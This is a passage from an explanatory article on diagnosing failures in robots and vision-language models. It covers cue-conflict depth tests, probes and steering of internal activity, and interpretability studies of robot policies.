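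The replay may also fail to reproduce the error. The forum post *EKF2 replay results don't match* describes a PX4 flight in which all the estimates became badly wrong. Replaying the log with the same settings gave different estimates. Until a replay reproduces the error, rerunning it with a changed setting gives little evidence about whether that setting caused the error.

The first visible divergence can also appear well after the fault. Schiaparelli's estimate of its angle was wrong from when its parachute opened, but its altitude readings conflicted only once the radar was on. Investigators therefore had to work backwards from the altitude conflict to the wrong angle, and then to the rotation sensor.

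Failures are even harder to explain in robots with many interacting modules. *DiMuRe* (2026), which concerns robots that diagnose and recover from their own faults, tried to label the first fault in each of 801 recorded episodes. Only 161 episodes (20%) had enough independent evidence to do so. In the others, the evidence was incomplete, several faults overlapped, or the robot began to recover before anyone could establish what had gone wrong first.

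A robot may correct an early error and then fail because of a later one. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) therefore attributes a failure to the earliest error that remained unresolved and prevented the robot from finishing. If a robot drops a cup, picks it up again and then puts it in the wrong place, the failure counts as a placement failure.

Investigators can replay a log through a neural network too. They may get the same wrong distance from the same image, but they won't find a line of code containing the false assumption. They have to infer the assumption from experiments on the network's behaviour, its internal activity, or the effects of changing that activity.

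### Making cues disagree

A cue-conflict test, like van Dijk and de Croon's test with pasted cars, shows which of two cues controls a network's output. Zou and Marttinen tested eleven vision-language models this way in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (October 2026). The task was to identify which of two objects was closer to the camera, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

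The main test used computer-generated pictures of two simple shapes in a room. The shapes didn't have to rest on the floor, so their distance, apparent size and vertical position could vary independently. There were 500 scenes for each of four conditions:

- Consistent: the closer object looked larger and was lower in the picture.
- Size conflict: the closer object looked smaller, and the two were equally high in the picture.
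- Vertical conflict: the closer object was higher in the picture, and the two looked equally large.
- Decorrelated: neither size nor vertical position predicted which object was closer.

Lighting, fog, walls and a checkerboard floor still provided valid information about distance, but Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 94.4% in consistent scenes to 50.2% with a size conflict and 42.8% with a vertical conflict. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 42.0% and 7.4%, respectively. The vertical conflict reduced accuracy more than the size conflict in eight of the eleven models. Neither a larger model nor extra training in spatial reasoning removed the problem.

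Accuracy also fell on real photographs, but by less. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 89.2% when the cues were consistent and 75.0% with a vertical conflict. A model might learn to rely on vertical position because it was a better guide to distance than apparent size in these photographs. When two objects were at clearly different heights in a picture, the lower one was closer 76.3% of the time. When their apparent sizes clearly differed, the larger one was closer only 58.1% of the time.

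Behavioural tests can expose shortcuts in robot policies too. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a fast-food packing task. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one burger before the fries. The policies learned to treat the sight of one remaining burger as the signal to pack the fries, without tracking whether they had packed a burger.

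### Reading depth from internal activity

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model failed to compute which object was closer, or computed it but didn't use it. To tell which, Zou and Marttinen trained probes to predict the closer object from the model's internal activity. They averaged this activity over the image patches covering each object, which gave two lists of numbers, c_A and c_B. Each probe based its prediction on a weighted sum of the differences, c_A − c_B. They trained the probes on the decorrelated scenes, where neither size nor vertical position alone would have helped.

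In the 500 scenes with a vertical conflict, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 42.8% correctly, but the depth order read from its activity was right in 99.0%. The readout was wrong in only 5 scenes, so the model's activity contained the right answer in at least 281 of the 286 scenes it got wrong.

Two controls make it unlikely that the probe succeeded without using depth, for example by learning that cups are usually closer than sofas. On photographs with a vertical conflict, the readout was right 82.6% of the time with the original image, 40.3% with a plain grey image and about 40% with an unrelated image. The grey image still leaves some information, because the probe reads from the places where the objects had been. The readout was also about as accurate on combinations of objects absent from the probe's training data (84.4%) as it was overall (84.5%).

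Still, a probe, like those in *DepthCues*, shows only that someone can extract the information. Showing that the information can affect the answer requires changing the information and checking whether the answer changes.

### Strengthening the depth signal

The probe's weights define a direction, v, in the space of possible internal activity. Moving an object's activity along v makes the probe more likely to read it as closer. Zou and Marttinen used this to strengthen the model's own depth signal:

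1. Calculate the readout z = v · (c_A − c_B), which is positive if object A seems closer.
2. If z is positive, add a multiple of v to the activity for object A and subtract the same amount from the activity for object B. If z is negative, do the reverse.
3. Let the remaining layers run normally and record the answer.

Nobody gives the model the correct answer for the test image. If the readout is wrong, the edit strengthens the error. Zou and Marttinen chose the layer and the size of the edit on separate data, and ran the full test on nine models. In the generated scenes with a vertical conflict, the edit raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 42.8% to 71.4%. The table shows each model's change in accuracy in percentage points.

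| Model | Generated, size conflict | Generated, vertical conflict | Photos, size conflict | Photos, vertical conflict | Photos, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +34.0 | +40.6 | +3.3 | +6.2 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +40.6 | +28.6 | +1.4 | +5.6 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +50.4 | +39.4 | +0.5 | +8.3 | −3.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | +41.6 | +39.6 | +12.0 | +15.3 | −1.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | +33.8 | +28.6 | +6.2 | +4.9 | −4.6 |
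| InternVL3-8B | +29.0 | +25.4 | +1.9 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3-38B | +5.8 | +8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | +8.6 | +3.6 | −7.7 | −1.4 | −6.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +20.8 | +10.2 | −6.7 | −5.6 | −8.9 |

Other changes to Qwen3-VL-8B either raised its 42.8% score much less or lowered it. Edits in random directions gave 41.5%, and editing along the depth direction at the point where the model prepares its answer gave 47.6%. Instructing the model not to rely on the two cues gave 36.0%, and supplying a separate depth map gave 51.8%. Reversing the edit shifted answers the opposite way. The improvement therefore depended on the edit's direction and location, and didn't come from disturbing the model in general.

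On photographs, the edit lowered both Gemma-4 models' accuracy in every condition. The edit may have strengthened an incorrect depth readout. Incorrect readouts account for most of the new errors that Qwen3-VL-8B made on consistent photographs, but Gemma-4-12B made most of its new errors when the readout was right. Being able to read depth from a model's activity therefore doesn't guarantee that strengthening the signal will improve its accuracy.

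The experiment shows that Qwen3-VL-8B's errors in the generated scenes were mostly not due to missing depth information, and that changing the activity in this direction can change its answers. It doesn't prove that a weak signal caused the original errors. In the generated scenes, the edit to each image patch was as large as the average activity at that layer, so it may have overridden the other cues through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. A more direct test would be to remove the signal and see whether the model fails on scenes it normally gets right.

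### Looking inside robot policies

Researchers have begun to use these methods on VLAs. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) presents itself as the first attempt to apply techniques developed for language models to large robotics models. Several 2026 studies also look for the causes of failures.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name another object within reach. In simulation, four policies went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of attempts and for the newly named one in 0.5–13.0%. On real robots, the VLA π0.5 completed the original task in 74.2% of attempts and the requested one in 5.8%. For GR00T N1.7, another VLA, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%.

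Probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly from both VLAs' activity. However, they read the activity at the words of the instruction, so they show only that the policy retained the name, not that it had found the object in the image. In one example, a policy told to pick up the BBQ sauce still directed its attention from those words to the tomato sauce. Jiang and colleagues also found that training on the robot tasks made the activity depend more on the scene and less on the named object, but they don't claim that this caused the failures.

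In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded the activity of the π0.5 network while a real robot arm did one task, then copied it into the network when the arm was instructed to do another. For one pair of tasks, the arm did the recorded task in all 26 attempts, and in 18 of 26 when the tasks were swapped. It never did the recorded task without the copied activity, and did it once in 48 attempts with random activity of the same strength.

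Grant and colleagues then moved the object from the recorded task by 10–15 cm. With the copied activity, the arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts, even when it closed on empty air. They conclude that the activity encodes a movement to fixed coordinates, and that this can explain why VLAs fail when objects move. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, because the copied activity came from near the end of the network, where it would be expected to encode the coming movement. Also, without the copied activity, the same policy went to the object's new position.

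Other researchers try to explain individual failures with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a policy's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, such as the gripper being near a bowl. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) named features automatically and kept a name only if it was right at least 90% of the time on new attempts. No features in an untrained copy of OpenVLA met this standard.

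These features can suggest different causes for failures that look the same. Suppose a gripper closes just short of a bowl. The policy may have estimated the bowl's position wrongly, or it may have issued the command to close too early. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, the method reports the early command as the cause.

However, the method usually identified the wrong type of failure. A language model turned the record of active features into a short diagnosis. The diagnosis was right for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about a third of π0.5's failures in simulation and 3 of 8 on a real robot. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to stages of the task that their list of concepts doesn't cover. On the real robot, the language model often confused failing to pick up a lid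 with failing to put it in place.

### Missing information and unused information

If a network never extracted the information it needed, engineers may have to change the sensor or teach the network to recognise something new. If the information is there but has too little influence, a better camera may not help. Probes and interventions can help to tell these cases apart:

| Probe | Effect of strengthening the signal | Likely diagnosis | Possible repair |
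|---|---|---|---|
| Finds nothing | Not testable | The information is missing, or the probe is too simple | A better view, another sensor or more varied training |
| Finds the information | Corrects errors | The information is present but has too little influence | Training examples in which the misleading cue fails |
| Finds the information | Little effect, or harm | Unclear | More tests before any repair |

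The gear-placing program described earlier fits the first row because its front camera showed the pegs in too little detail. Qwen3-VL-8B's errors in the generated scenes fit the second row, and Gemma-4's errors on photographs fit the third.

A probe's failure to find information is weak evidence that the information is missing. When Zou and Marttinen probed Gemma-4-12B's image data just before its main layers, they could read the depth order only 66.0% of the time. After the first of those layers, accuracy was close to 100%. That layer receives no other information about the image, so the depth order must already have been in the data, in a form that the probe couldn't read.

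*ProbeAct* (2026) describes a repair for cases where a VLA's activity contains information that the VLA doesn't use. A probe reads an object's position from that activity, and a separate program checks whether the object moves with the gripper. If the gripper has closed on nothing, the program adjusts the robot's movements to steer it back to the object, without changing the VLA. Podolinsky and colleagues use the type of failure their monitor predicts to choose a remedy. In one simulated example, this let a robot put a mug on a shelf instead of leaving it on the table.

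### Are these explanations stories fitted afterwards?

A network has so many internal features that researchers might always find one that seems to explain a failure. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) show how plausible such explanations can look in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* They split OpenVLA's activity into 2,048 features and ran the model 500 times on ten tasks. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed. The feature's automatically generated description is that the arm moves towards a moka pot without picking it up.

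But OpenVLA succeeded in only 12% of its attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. A feature that merely recognised this task would also seem to predict failure, since about 26 of every 30 attempts at it would fail. The failures linked to feature 480 came from four tasks, so this explanation is less likely for that feature, although it could still be responding to something those tasks share.

Rogers and colleagues tested the descriptions on new video clips. On average, a clip that matched a feature's activity scored higher than one that didn't 76% of the time, compared with 58% when they shuffled the descriptions. One description, of an open gripper approaching a moka pot, scored 42%, far below its shuffled comparison. A low score can rule out a bad description, but a high score shows only that the description fits when the feature is active. They offer their descriptions as candidate causes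 and didn't intervene on the features.

An intervention is a harder test of an explanation because the explanation has to predict what will change. Ahmed and colleagues held individual features at a high value while the policies ran. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. In π0.5, it moved the arm the opposite way. Holding the feature named for movement along +x high cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The name had passed its tests on new attempts, so those tests alone would have suggested that the arm would move more along +x. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions.

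Interventions resolve only part of the objection. They can push a network into a state it would never reach on its own, and an effect averaged over hundreds of scenes doesn't identify the cause of one particular crash. The explanation also may not apply elsewhere. On CV-Bench, another set of images, strengthening the depth signal lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 95.7% to 93.5%, even though Zou and Marttinen had refitted the depth direction for those images.

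In simulation, investigators can test an explanation on the failed attempt itself. Rogers and colleagues restored saved states from failed runs and ran OpenVLA several times from each. They defined the point of no return as the time after which its estimated chance of success stayed at 10% or less. A later mistake can't be what made failure so likely. Investigators could restore a state from just before that point, change only the suspected feature and see whether the robot succeeds more often. On a physical robot, they can rerun the software on the same images, but they can't exactly restore every object, contact and movement.
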